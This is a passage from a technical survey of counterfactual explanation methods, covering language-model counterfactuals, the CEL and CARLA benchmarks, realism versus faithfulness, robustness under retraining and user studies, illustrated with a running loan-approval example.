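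On school mathematics problems, its validity was 13%. In one example, a similar Llama model had correctly answered 16 and had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. A target number is much stricter than a target class, because only one number counts as a success.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also showed why the check should be run in a new conversation. When the earlier request stayed in the conversation, Llama's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 13% to 61%, and that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 0% to 86%. The request included the desired answer, so the models may have repeated it.

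*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models are no newer than the ones Mayne and colleagues used, so the study is more a test of model size than of recent progress. The table shows results for the smallest and largest model in each family when the prompt asked for minimal changes.

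| Model | Film reviews: valid, edit distance | Inference: valid, edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3%, 50% | 22%, 26% |
| Llama 70B | 82%, 12% | 87%, 22% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17%, 39% | 53%, 24% |
| Qwen 72B | 94%, 22% | 94%, 23% |

On average, each doubling in model size raised validity by about 12 percentage points. The same pattern appears in the earlier study for Llama, where the larger model did better on all six datasets, but not for Mistral, where the larger model did worse on three. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words first and then change only those. This usually made the edits smaller. It raised validity in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

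High validity here is consistent with the trade-off Mayne and colleagues found, because nobody knows the nearest counterfactual to a film review. In the sample exchange from Kalyvas and colleagues, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit changes seven of the sentence's 11 words and reverses all three criticisms, though reversing one or two might have been enough.

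### Training models to predict their own behaviour

If models fail because training doesn't reward self-prediction, training them to do it might help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models can judge if a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, a simpler skill than writing a counterfactual. An AI agent found odd behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

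Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on thousands of such results. Both became much better at predicting the effect of new edits, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. They also trained two 8-billion-parameter models on their own and each other's behaviour. Each predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. They therefore found no sign that models of this size have special access to the causes of their own answers, so a user might learn as much by asking a different model.

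This kind of training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that an edit that flipped the decision at the start of training may no longer do so later. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) therefore compares a trained model's explanations with both its original and its new behaviour.

### Fluent text and the meaning of a label

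When language models write counterfactuals, the requirement that the text be fluent replaces the requirement that it lie close to the data manifold. This is a loose requirement, since a sentence can be fluent without resembling anything the classifier normally receives. For example, the four-floor house that o3 kept proposing can be described fluently however modest the original house was. MiCE is somewhat stricter because its editor is trained on the classifier's training data.

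The prompt names the target class with a word such as "positive" or "business", and the first edit reflects what the language model associates with that word. Suppose a sentiment classifier has wrongly learned that any mention of a sequel makes a review negative. A language model asked for a positive version will probably replace the criticisms and leave the sequel in. The classifier can be used to reject edits that don't change its prediction, but not to supply an edit that the language model never generates. MiCE is more likely to find the edit that removes the sequel, because the classifier's gradients would point to that word. Even a valid edit may therefore be unfaithful, because it may reveal more about what the language model associates with the class than about what the classifier has learned.

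## The families compared on assumptions, cost and shared benchmarks

In the table, "valid if returned" means that the algorithm checks its candidates with the classifier but may miss a valid counterfactual that exists.

| Family | Access to the model | Stand-in for the data manifold | What counts as the target class | Guarantee | Work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter, DiCE) | gradients | none, apart from optional feature ranges | a score to reach or pass | none | one or more gradient searches |
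| Solvers for linear models and networks (Ustun, MACE) | all weights or rules | rules written by the user | the model's exact output | nearest answer, or proof that none exists | one or more solver runs |
| Solvers for tree ensembles (OCEAN, CPCF, CF-Maps) | every split and leaf | an isolation forest, if used | the model's exact output | nearest answer, if the solver finishes | one solver run, or a search of stored boxes |
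| Density constraints (convex method, PPCEF, FACE) | weights, gradients or predictions | regions of high estimated density | the model's output plus a minimum density | convex method: nearest answer in its approximate region; FACE: a valid real record; PPCEF: none | convex programs, a gradient search or a path search |
| Autoencoder penalties (CEM, prototypes) | gradients or predictions | low reconstruction error or closeness to a prototype | usually any class except the original | valid if returned | several gradient searches |
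| Latent search (REVISE, C-CHVAE, LAPACE) | gradients or predictions | the decoder's outputs | the first decoded input with the new prediction, or a typical member (LAPACE) | valid if returned | repeated decoding and prediction |
| GANs (StylEx, CounteRGAN) | gradients or scores | outputs that pass the discriminator | a high score for a named class | none | one pass, or a search over style coordinates |
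| Diffusion (DiME, ACE, DVCE) | gradients | outputs of denoising | a named class, often well past the boundary | none | repeated denoising, up to about 1,800 network runs |
| Flow matching (LeapFactual, CounterFlow, FlowCF) | gradients or labels, mostly during training | examples that the model assigns to the class | resemblance to those examples | none, though LeapFactual checks each leap | 1 to 40 steps, or repeated leaps |
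| Language models (MiCE, iFlip) | gradients or predictions | fluent text | a label given to the editor and checked by the classifier | valid if returned | repeated rewriting |

The last column leaves out preparation, which a bank may have to repeat whenever it retrains its classifier. Gradient search works on the new model immediately. REVISE can keep its VAE, but StylEx, CounterFlow and FlowCF must be retrained because their training uses the classifier's outputs. PPCEF needs a new flow only if the old one was trained on the classifier's predictions.

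### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that an explanation method might have and work out which can hold together. From these they derive five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods, including Wachter's search, DiCE and CEM, aim at a single type, the *credulous sufficient reason*. This is a set of new feature values that changes the prediction when substituted into one particular input. The nine properties therefore do not distinguish the families in the table. Amgoud and Cooper treat plausibility and actionability as further criteria for choosing among counterfactuals of the same type.

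A *sceptical sufficient reason* changes the prediction whatever values the other features take. For example, an income of 2.67 secures the loan for any non-negative savings. An income of 2.33 is only a credulous reason because whether it secures the loan depends on the applicant's savings.

Sceptical reasons do not always exist. Suppose a model approves people who have either a mortgage or a car loan but not both, and it has refused someone with neither. Taking out a mortgage would change the decision only while the person has no car loan, and taking out both would lead to another refusal, so no set of new values works regardless of the rest. This illustrates Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorem that no method can always give an answer while using only new values and guaranteeing the change whatever the other features are.

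Their complexity results come closer to separating the families. Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes one run of the classifier, but confirming that it is the nearest one is co-NP-complete when the classifier is an arbitrary Boolean formula. One closer counterfactual refutes the claim, but most researchers believe that no equally short proof of it exists in general. To show that it has given an applicant the smallest possible change, a bank therefore needs a solver's certificate or a classifier simple enough to analyse directly.

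### The CEL benchmark

Researchers who propose a method usually choose their own datasets, classifiers and settings, so it is hard to tell how much of a better score is due to the algorithm. The *CEL* benchmark, from July 2026, runs 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same protocol. It trains a neural network for every task, plus a logistic regression for classification tasks or a linear regression for regression tasks. It uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. If a dataset has more than two classes, it uses only one pair.

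The main classification results cover seven of the ten methods that explain single cases, on seven datasets, and average over both classifiers. PPCEF and C-CHVAE combined near-perfect validity with high density. CADEX, which adapts adversarial attacks to respect feature constraints, produced the closest counterfactuals, followed by PPCEF and C-CHVAE. However, it was only moderately successful at changing predictions on datasets with both numerical and categorical features. DiCE changed the fewest features, followed by prototype guidance. SACE, which works from past cases, produced much more distant counterfactuals than the others.

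No method did best on every measure. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports a similar conflict in a comparison of eight algorithms on 140 datasets, where Wachter's search was at one end of the ranking for plausibility and at the other end for diversity.

Combining the measures into one score would require weights, and the user study by Liedeker and colleagues suggests that no fixed weights would suit every dataset. One of their metrics, how unrelated the changed features are to each other, correlated negatively with people's ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data.

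Four of the 14 methods look for changes that work for many people at once. AReS, which looks for a single fixed change, produced valid counterfactuals for only 17% of cases on the Adult data. GLOBE-CE fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary from person to person, and all or nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid. For regression, the benchmark includes only two methods, Wachter's search and a Bayesian optimiser called CEARM. Both came similarly close to the requested value, but Wachter's search was about nine times faster and its answers had higher density. A search with no plausibility term can therefore still produce plausible answers on some problems.

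The timings are harder to interpret. C-CHVAE was the fastest of the seven plotted methods, averaging 11.7 seconds, and prototype guidance was the slowest at 474.4 seconds. The same paper's conclusion reports under one second for Wachter's search. The library's guide, *Counterfactual Methods*, rates C-CHVAE as "slow" and DiCE as "fast". One possible reason for the disagreement is VAE training time, which may or may not be included in the 11.7 seconds.

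The main text also does not state whether each time covers one explanation or a whole test set. Prototype guidance took a few seconds or less per search in Van Looveren and Klaise's main tests, so 474 seconds probably covers many explanations. Studies also differ in what they time. The comparison on 140 datasets excludes the time its own method takes to build a graph of relationships between features, because later queries can reuse the graph.

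### Measuring realism with a method's own objective

CEL scores realism with the same kind of flow that guides PPCEF's search, so the measure favours PPCEF. The justification for this flow also comes from the PPCEF study by Wielopolski and colleagues. Two of CEL's four authors, Oleksii Furman and Maciej Zięba, helped develop PPCEF, and the library's documentation page *PPCEF* describes PPCEF as the "flagship method".

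PPCEF and its evaluation may share a trained flow as well as a type of model. In the example code in the *CEL* readme, one flow both guides PPCEF and scores the results. The code also passes the same density threshold to the search and to one of the plausibility metrics. The benchmark's protocol mentions fitting only one density estimator in each fold, so it probably shares the flow in the same way. If so, PPCEF can benefit from any region where that flow overestimates the density.

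PPCEF's density score also depends on the threshold, which the example sets at the 25th percentile of the log-densities of the test records, whereas the original PPCEF study used the median of the training records. A higher threshold would tend to raise the score and move the counterfactuals further from the factual. PPCEF's counterfactuals may still be realistic, since an isolation forest in the original study gave them normal scores on average. But CEL's density results are weak evidence that PPCEF is more realistic than methods that optimise something else. They are stronger evidence that C-CHVAE is realistic, because it scored well without using the flow.

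Outlier measures give a different ranking. CEL's conclusion credits SACE with the strongest "manifold adherence", a phrase that the paper elsewhere connects with the local outlier factor (LOF). For a point x with k nearest records z, this is

LOF(x) = (1/k) Σ lrd(z) / lrd(x)

where lrd, the *local reachability density*, is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest records. LOF therefore compares the density around x with the density around its neighbours.

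Suppose a few retired applicants lie about 1 unit apart. A counterfactual 1 unit from its nearest neighbours in this group has a local outlier factor (LOF) of about 1, which is normal, although few people resemble it. Another counterfactual lies 0.5 units from a crowded group whose members are 0.05 units apart. Its LOF is about 10, although it is closer to real records. Methods that move towards crowded regions score better on density, while methods that stay close to real cases, including rare ones, can score better on LOF.

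LOF also favours methods that use it to select counterfactuals. *ACE* (2025), a sampling method unrelated to the image method of the same name, discards every candidate whose LOF exceeds a limit, typically 1.5. OCEAN and CPCF constrain the isolation-forest score, CEM constrains the reconstruction error, and FACE returns real records. Almost every common measure of realism is part of some method's objective. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) warns against treating LOF or isolation forests as a gold standard, even though its own method does well on both.

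A method can lead by a wide margin on one measure and barely at all on another. In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), the proposed method scored 7 to 12 times better than two competitors on one dataset when plausibility was measured with a distance that allows for differences in timing. But an isolation forest gave the three methods almost equal scores of 1.000, 0.987 and 0.984.

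The data used to fit the measure also matter. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in a catalogue of such measures that an outlier test can use the full dataset or only the counterfactual's class. In the loan example, a counterfactual at (2, 2) looks normal among all past applicants, because many refused applicants are nearby, but it lies at the edge of the approved group.

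Some studies score different methods with different density models. *PAR* (2026) groups numerical features into ranges for its own method and scores that method with a density model fitted to the grouped data, but it scores the competing methods with a model fitted to the raw features. The probability of an income range and the density at an exact income are different quantities, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi avoid this problem in their tests of FlowCF by calculating every metric on the original features, although they do not measure realism.

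### Failed searches and the missing solver

Validity also has more than one definition. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi divide the number of valid counterfactuals by the number of people who needed an explanation. CEL defines validity as the success rate of the counterfactuals a method generated, and its library has a separate metric for coverage. If a search returns answers for 60 of 100 applicants and all 60 are valid, its validity is 60% under the first definition and may be 100% under the second. This could partly explain why prototype guidance does well on validity in CEL but produced valid counterfactuals for fewer than half the cases in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. The classifiers also differed, since Liedeker and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees.

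CEL includes no exact solver, so its distances show which of the tested methods came closest, but not whether CADEX's counterfactuals are 1% or 100% further away than necessary. An exact baseline would have been easy to add for the half of the classifiers that are logistic regressions, because Ustun and colleagues' solver handles these almost instantly. Its absence is easier to understand for the neural networks, since the example network in the readme has two layers of 256 units and is far larger than the networks that already slowed MACE down. The benchmark results also cover no tree ensembles.

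CEL's list of methods mistakenly cites Karimi, Barthe and colleagues' paper on MACE as the source of C-CHVAE. CEL's paper describes C-CHVAE as a method based on variational autoencoders, and the readme expands its name to "Conditional Heterogeneous VAE". The C-CHVAE results therefore evaluate a latent search, not MACE.

### From CARLA to CEL

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark, did include an integer program. It compared 11 methods on three datasets, again with logistic regression and a neural network. It measured realism with *yNN*, the share of a counterfactual's five nearest records that the classifier also approves. It also counted *redundant* changes, which one could undo individually without losing the approval. In the loan example, the counterfactual (3, 3) has one redundant change, because (3, 1) still scores 10.

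The table gives some of their results for the neural network on the Adult data. AR-LIME applies Ustun and colleagues' integer program to a linear approximation of the network near the factual.

| Method | yNN | Redundant changes | Success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.62 | 0.00 | 28% | 1.59 |
| DiCE | 0.71 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Wachter | 0.23 | 4.45 | 50% | 15.72 |
| CEM | 0.26 | 3.96 | 100% | 1.10 |
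| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 0.60 | 5.11 | 100% | 4.31 |
| REVISE | 0.20 | 8.65 | 100% | 8.33 |

AR-LIME's success rate was only 28%, partly because the solver's guarantee covers the linear approximation and its best answer may not change the network's prediction. But even with logistic regression, which needs no approximation, the integer program succeeded for only 52% of people on Adult and 39% on a credit dataset. Growing Spheres, the random search described earlier, found valid answers for everyone and rarely changed features that should have stayed fixed. Most of these people could therefore have got a better prediction, and the integer program probably failed because its list of permitted changes was too narrow.

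Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that methods using a generative model or a graph of real records produce fewer outliers. Their evidence is weak for the neural network on Adult. The average yNN was 0.48 for these methods and 0.42 for the others, and DiCE scored higher than both FACE and REVISE. The gap was wider on the credit data, but 93% of those records belong to the favourable class, so even randomly chosen neighbours would give a high score. yNN also ignores how far away the neighbours are, so the impossible loan applicant at (50, 50) would get a perfect score of 1, because the nearest past applicants all have high incomes and savings.

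CEL's density score can in principle detect such cases, which is an improvement on yNN. CEL also has six times as many datasets as CARLA and keeps categorical features intact, whereas CARLA reduced each to two values, such as "US" and "non-US". But CEL drops FACE, REVISE and the integer program. Only Wachter's search, DiCE and CEM appear in both benchmarks, so comparing the benchmarks reveals little about progress over those five years. DiCE changes few features in both, even though they used separate protocols.

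Guidotti also found no method that did well on every property. Methods that return real records or combine real feature values had the best overall balance but were not outstanding on any single measure. A benchmark that reports only the winner for each measure would therefore make these methods look worse than they are.

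## Whether realistic counterfactuals still describe the classifier

A benchmark can rate a counterfactual as valid, close and realistic without testing whether it shows how the classifier decides. Suppose a second bank approves applicants when x1 + 3x2 ≥ 8, giving savings three times the weight of income. The first bank's rule, 3x1 + x2 ≥ 8, reverses those weights. Both banks refuse the applicant at (1, 1), and a search along the line x1 = x2, where past applicants lie, returns (2, 2) for both. If the search can leave that line, the nearest approved points are (2.2, 1.4) for the first bank and (1.4, 2.2) for the second. The changes in income and savings are then in the same ratio as each bank's weights.

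A third bank might ignore savings and approve anyone with an income of at least 2. The restricted search would again return (2, 2), and the applicant would wrongly conclude that the bank requires higher savings. The counterfactual is valid for all three banks, but it has low *faithfulness* because it reflects how income and savings go together in the data more than what each model has learned.

### The case for realism

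The nearest counterfactual can also mislead, because it may lie in a region where the classifier had no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should not depend on artifacts of training in such regions. They give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation unrelated to any existing medical case would be useless and possibly dangerous.

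They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the model predicts the target class all along the path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket of the target class that contains no such example. To look for pockets near a factual, their test works as follows:

1. Find the nearest correctly classified training example of another class, and draw a ball around the factual that just reaches it.
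2. Sample many points in the ball, and keep those that the model assigns to that class.
3. Link any two of these points that are less than ε apart. Points that a chain of links connects to the training example are justified.
4. Extend the search outwards to more distant training examples. Any group of points that stops growing without reaching one is unjustified.

Laugel and colleagues ran this test on four datasets. They then took the cases where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified, and checked the counterfactuals that three existing methods, including Growing Spheres, generated for them.

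| Dataset and classifier | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Justified answers in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

Pockets were common, but the counterfactuals often fell outside them. In the reoffending data, most cases had a pocket nearby, yet at least 94% of the counterfactuals were justified, even in the high-risk cases.

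A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. A linear classifier's approval region has no isolated pockets, so all its counterfactuals are justified, including the loan applicant at (50, 50). Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition of justified. Their test therefore supports the claim that some counterfactuals exist only because of a local irregularity in the classifier, which is narrower than the general case for realism.

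*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) points out that searches for the nearest change implicitly draw counterfactuals from a ball around the original input instead of from the data. Someone who reads many of these counterfactuals may get a distorted picture of what approved applicants are like.

A realistic counterfactual can still give an unrepresentative explanation of the classifier. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a search that stays on the data manifold can exploit a local variation that is atypical of how the classifier behaves elsewhere. The paper lists DiME, ACE and FastDiME among the methods that do not protect against this.

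### ECCCo

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original, and a method that minimises the network's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, produced the most realistic 7. The network gave all three images a high probability of being a 7, so validity can't show which image best represents what the network has learned.

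They define a plausible counterfactual as one that could have come from the real distribution of the target class, p(x | target class). A faithful one could have come from p_θ(x | target class), the distribution implied by the classifier's own parameters θ. To get this second distribution, they use the classifier's *logit* for the target class, the raw score that it later converts into a probability. The *energy* of an input is minus this logit,

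E(x) = −logit(x), with p_θ(x | target class) proportional to exp(−E(x)),

so inputs with low energy count as typical of the class. A program can draw samples from this distribution by starting at a random input and repeating the step

x ← x − (ε²/2)∇E(x) + εr

where r is random noise and ε sets the step size. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from a counterfactual to such samples, and *implausibility* is its average distance to real members of the target class.

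Their method, ECCCo, needs no generative model. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ cost(x′, x) + λ₂E(x′) + λ₃Ω(x′)

The first two terms are much the same as in Wachter's search. The third moves the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier scores as typical of the target class. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures with *conformal prediction*. This technique uses examples held out from training to find out how poorly the model tends to score the correct label. For a new input, it then lists every label whose score is no worse than a threshold based on those examples. A clear 7 might get only the label 7, while an ambiguous image might get both 7 and 9. To make the length of this list differentiable, ECCCo adds up each label's probability of being on it:

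Ω = max(0, Σ P(label is on the list) − κ)

If three labels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and κ is 1, the penalty is 0.6.

The table shows results on Californian house-price data for a group of ordinary neural networks and a group of *joint energy models*, which learn both to classify inputs and to give real inputs low energy. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the data's main directions of variation. Lower numbers are better.

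| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness, implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness, implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04, 1.13 | 1.71, 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96, 0.58 | 1.39, 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69, 1.94 | 1.40, 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88, 1.20 | 1.28, 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo was 9% less unfaithful than Wachter's search but 72% less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues regard such results as correct, because a model that has not learned what realistic inputs look like should get unrealistic explanations. For the joint energy models, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo. Realism and faithfulness therefore conflict much less when the classifier has learned the data distribution. On the digit images, the methods' unfaithfulness differed by about 3% or less.

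These scores favour ECCCo because its search lowers the same energy that defines the samples used to measure unfaithfulness. A deeper problem with the definition of faithfulness is that two networks can give identical predicted probabilities but different energies. Adding the same amount to every class's logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, even if that amount varies from input to input. Ordinary training optimises only the predictions, so the energy may reflect properties of the network that never affect its decisions.

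If we use the approval score as the logit in the loan example, the first bank's energy falls fastest in the direction (3, 1) and the second bank's in the direction (1, 3), so ECCCo can tell the two classifiers apart. But both energies keep falling as income and savings rise, so an applicant at (50, 50) counts as more typical of approved applicants than any real one. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they limit the energy term.

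In their later work on counterfactual training, Altmeyer and colleagues argue that realism should depend on the model rather than the explanation method. They warn that a search can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones, hiding that weakness. Their training can also make a classifier less sensitive to features that people cannot change, such as age. With those features fixed, this reduced the average change needed to reach a valid counterfactual by 19%.

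### Do realistic counterfactuals survive retraining?

A common practical argument for realism is that banks retrain their models, so an applicant may spend a year working towards a counterfactual that the new model rejects. Vidal and Ferry note that optimal counterfactuals are especially unstable because they often lie close to the decision boundary.

The loan example suggests why realistic counterfactuals might be more likely to stay valid after retraining. Records along the line x1 = x2 show how much income and savings matter together, but not how to divide the weight between them. Any rule w1x1 + w2x2 ≥ 8 whose weights add up to 4 gives the same decisions on that line. This is an example of *predictive multiplicity*, in which several equally accurate models disagree about some inputs. If retraining changes the first bank's weights from 3 and 1 to 2.9 and 1.1, (2.2, 1.4) scores 7.92 and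 the bank refuses it, while (2, 2) still scores 8. The realistic counterfactual stays valid because its score depends only on the sum of the weights, so it also reveals nothing about how the model divides them.

Realism would not keep (2, 2) approved if the threshold rose to 8.1, because (2, 2) has no margin. The application (2.5, 1.5) does have a margin. It scores 9 under the original rule and 8.9 after the small change in weights, but only 7 under the second bank's rule. Its margin would keep it approved after a slight update, but not under a replacement model that reverses the weights.

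Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested the argument on two credit datasets. They generated counterfactuals for one model with C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and Ustun and colleagues' integer program, then checked whether they remained valid for other models with similar error rates. The models were linear classifiers and random forests. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals stayed valid more often in almost every comparison, though they did slightly worse on home-loan data when generated for random forests and tested on linear models.

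C-CHVAE's counterfactuals also required larger changes on both datasets, so the test cannot separate the benefit of realism from the benefit of moving further from the original input. C-CHVAE was also the only realistic method tested. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, describe the validity of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals under the alternative models as improved but still "much lower than 100%".

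Pawelczyk and colleagues also state that, with a perfect generative model, a counterfactual supported by the data is less than twice as far away as the nearest one. This limit cannot hold for every classifier if the counterfactual must be valid. Suppose a bank penalised savings and approved applicants when 3x1 − 2x2 ≥ 2. The nearest approved point to (1, 1) would be 0.28 away, but the nearest approved point on the line of past applicants would be (2, 2), which is five times as far.

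In a more recent benchmark, *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) separate different kinds of retraining. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. The eight kinds of alteration included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the parameters. They kept each counterfactual fixed and counted how many altered networks still assigned it to the target class. They compared six methods designed for robustness with Wachter's search and a method that returns the nearest real record with the desired prediction.

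On breast cancer data, Wachter's counterfactuals stayed valid 96% of the time under small parameter changes, but only 50% of the time when the network was retrained from new starting weights. For APΔS, a method that certifies its counterfactuals against small parameter changes, validity fell from 94% to 11% in the same comparison. The certificate does not cover retraining. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of test predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%.

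The nearest real records are a useful test of realism. They were about as far from the factuals as the robust methods' counterfactuals were, and nearly as robust on the breast cancer data. On the other three datasets they were 12 to 18 percentage points less robust, so being real and distant was not enough to match the robust methods.

The most robust method, RobX, also moves candidates towards real records but adds a test of the model's score. It makes many small random changes to a candidate and subtracts the standard deviation of the target-class probability from its mean. If the result is too low, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby training record that passes the test. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals stayed valid for every dataset and type of change. A stricter threshold on home-loan data raised their average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 with little or no gain in robustness.

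Kostrzewa and Zięba did not measure plausibility or include methods that search latent space, so they did not repeat the 2020 comparison. But their results suggest that a high, steady score matters as well as realism. Two other methods from 2026 treat robustness and realism as separate requirements. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a normalizing flow alongside a group of alternative models, and the user sets the minimum average probability that these models must give the target class. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) searches for counterfactuals near the data manifold whose predictions have high confidence and low variance, and gives a guarantee for model changes of a stated size.

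### Do people learn more from realistic counterfactuals?

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected people to learn more from plausible counterfactuals, because examples from the training data should help them understand that data accurately. They tested this with an online game in which players feed a group of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined how much the group grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw counterfactuals showing which choices would have given better results. Some players got the closest counterfactuals, and the others got only combinations that appeared in the training data.

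The rule behind the game was hard to guess. Growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the player chose one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 26 of the 100 participants for reasons such as inattention or repeating the same answers, which left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw the closest counterfactuals did better than those who saw plausible ones. Their groups of aliens grew larger as the game went on, and the difference between the two sets of players was significant in the last two rounds. The players did not differ significantly in decision time, in how useful they found the explanations, or in how well they could later name the plants that mattered. On that last measure, those who saw plausible counterfactuals scored slightly higher, and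 only they did significantly better than chance.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change from a player's own choice is easier to learn from, and that people with no knowledge of aliens cannot tell which diets are realistic. The game's design also supports another explanation. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers trained the tree on a sample of it, so a combination missing from the sample was no less realistic than one in it. The plausibility constraint mostly made the counterfactuals more distant, so the study is better evidence that unnecessary distance slows learning than that realism slows it. The result could be different in a loan application, where some combinations are absurd.

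People may learn fairly little from any single counterfactual. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which counterfactuals that gave an interval of values significantly improved people's understanding of a model compared with no explanation, but those that gave one value per feature did not. An applicant can learn more about where the decision changes from an interval than from a single point, whether or not that point is realistic.

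People who want advice do not always prefer the closest counterfactual either. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 crowd workers to choose between counterfactuals, and proximity matched their choices in only 64% of cases. A model of how people judge and choose between counterfactuals predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. This small study measured preference, not learning, so it does not contradict the results of the alien game. Robustness has been studied even less with users, and none of the studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed tested how users react when a counterfactual stops working.

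### Auditing a model and advising a person

Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish between using counterfactuals to understand a model's decision boundary near an individual and using them to recommend what that person should do. For one refused applicant in their credit data, the same counterfactuals serve these two purposes differently. This applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60 to 89 days late.

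| Method | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Growing Spheres | 2.77 | 0.25 | 4.08 |
| Integer program | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C-CHVAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The integer program's answer is absurd as advice, because following it would mean paying 60 to 89 days late twice, but it may be the most useful of the three to an auditor. The program finds the smallest change that leads to approval, so its answer suggests that some late payments improve an applicant's chances under the model, a fault that the bank should investigate. C-CHVAE's answer is sensible advice but doesn't reveal this fault.

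An auditor can recover some of the missing information from a realistic counterfactual by undoing its changes one at a time. Starting from (2, 2), restoring the applicant's original savings gives (2, 1), which scores 7 at the first bank and 5 at the second. Restoring the original income instead gives (1, 2), with the scores reversed. The auditor can infer the weights from these scores, but not from (2, 2) alone. At the third bank, (2, 1) still gets the loan, which shows that savings were irrelevant. This test works only because the auditor runs the model on applications away from the line of past applicants. An auditor who sees only decisions can identify the third bank but cannot distinguish the first two, because both refuse (2, 1) and (1, 2).

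An applicant who wants advice has less need to know the weights. Any of the three banks would approve an applicant who can reach (2, 2), and a counterfactual further past the decision boundary would be more likely to hold after retraining. But a realistic counterfactual is still not a plan, since raising income may not raise savings, and an action that satisfies the bank may harm the applicant in other ways. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* gives the example of moving to a better-paid job with worse health insurance. The bank can truthfully say that it would approve someone at (2, 2), but not that it refused the loan because both income and savings were too low.
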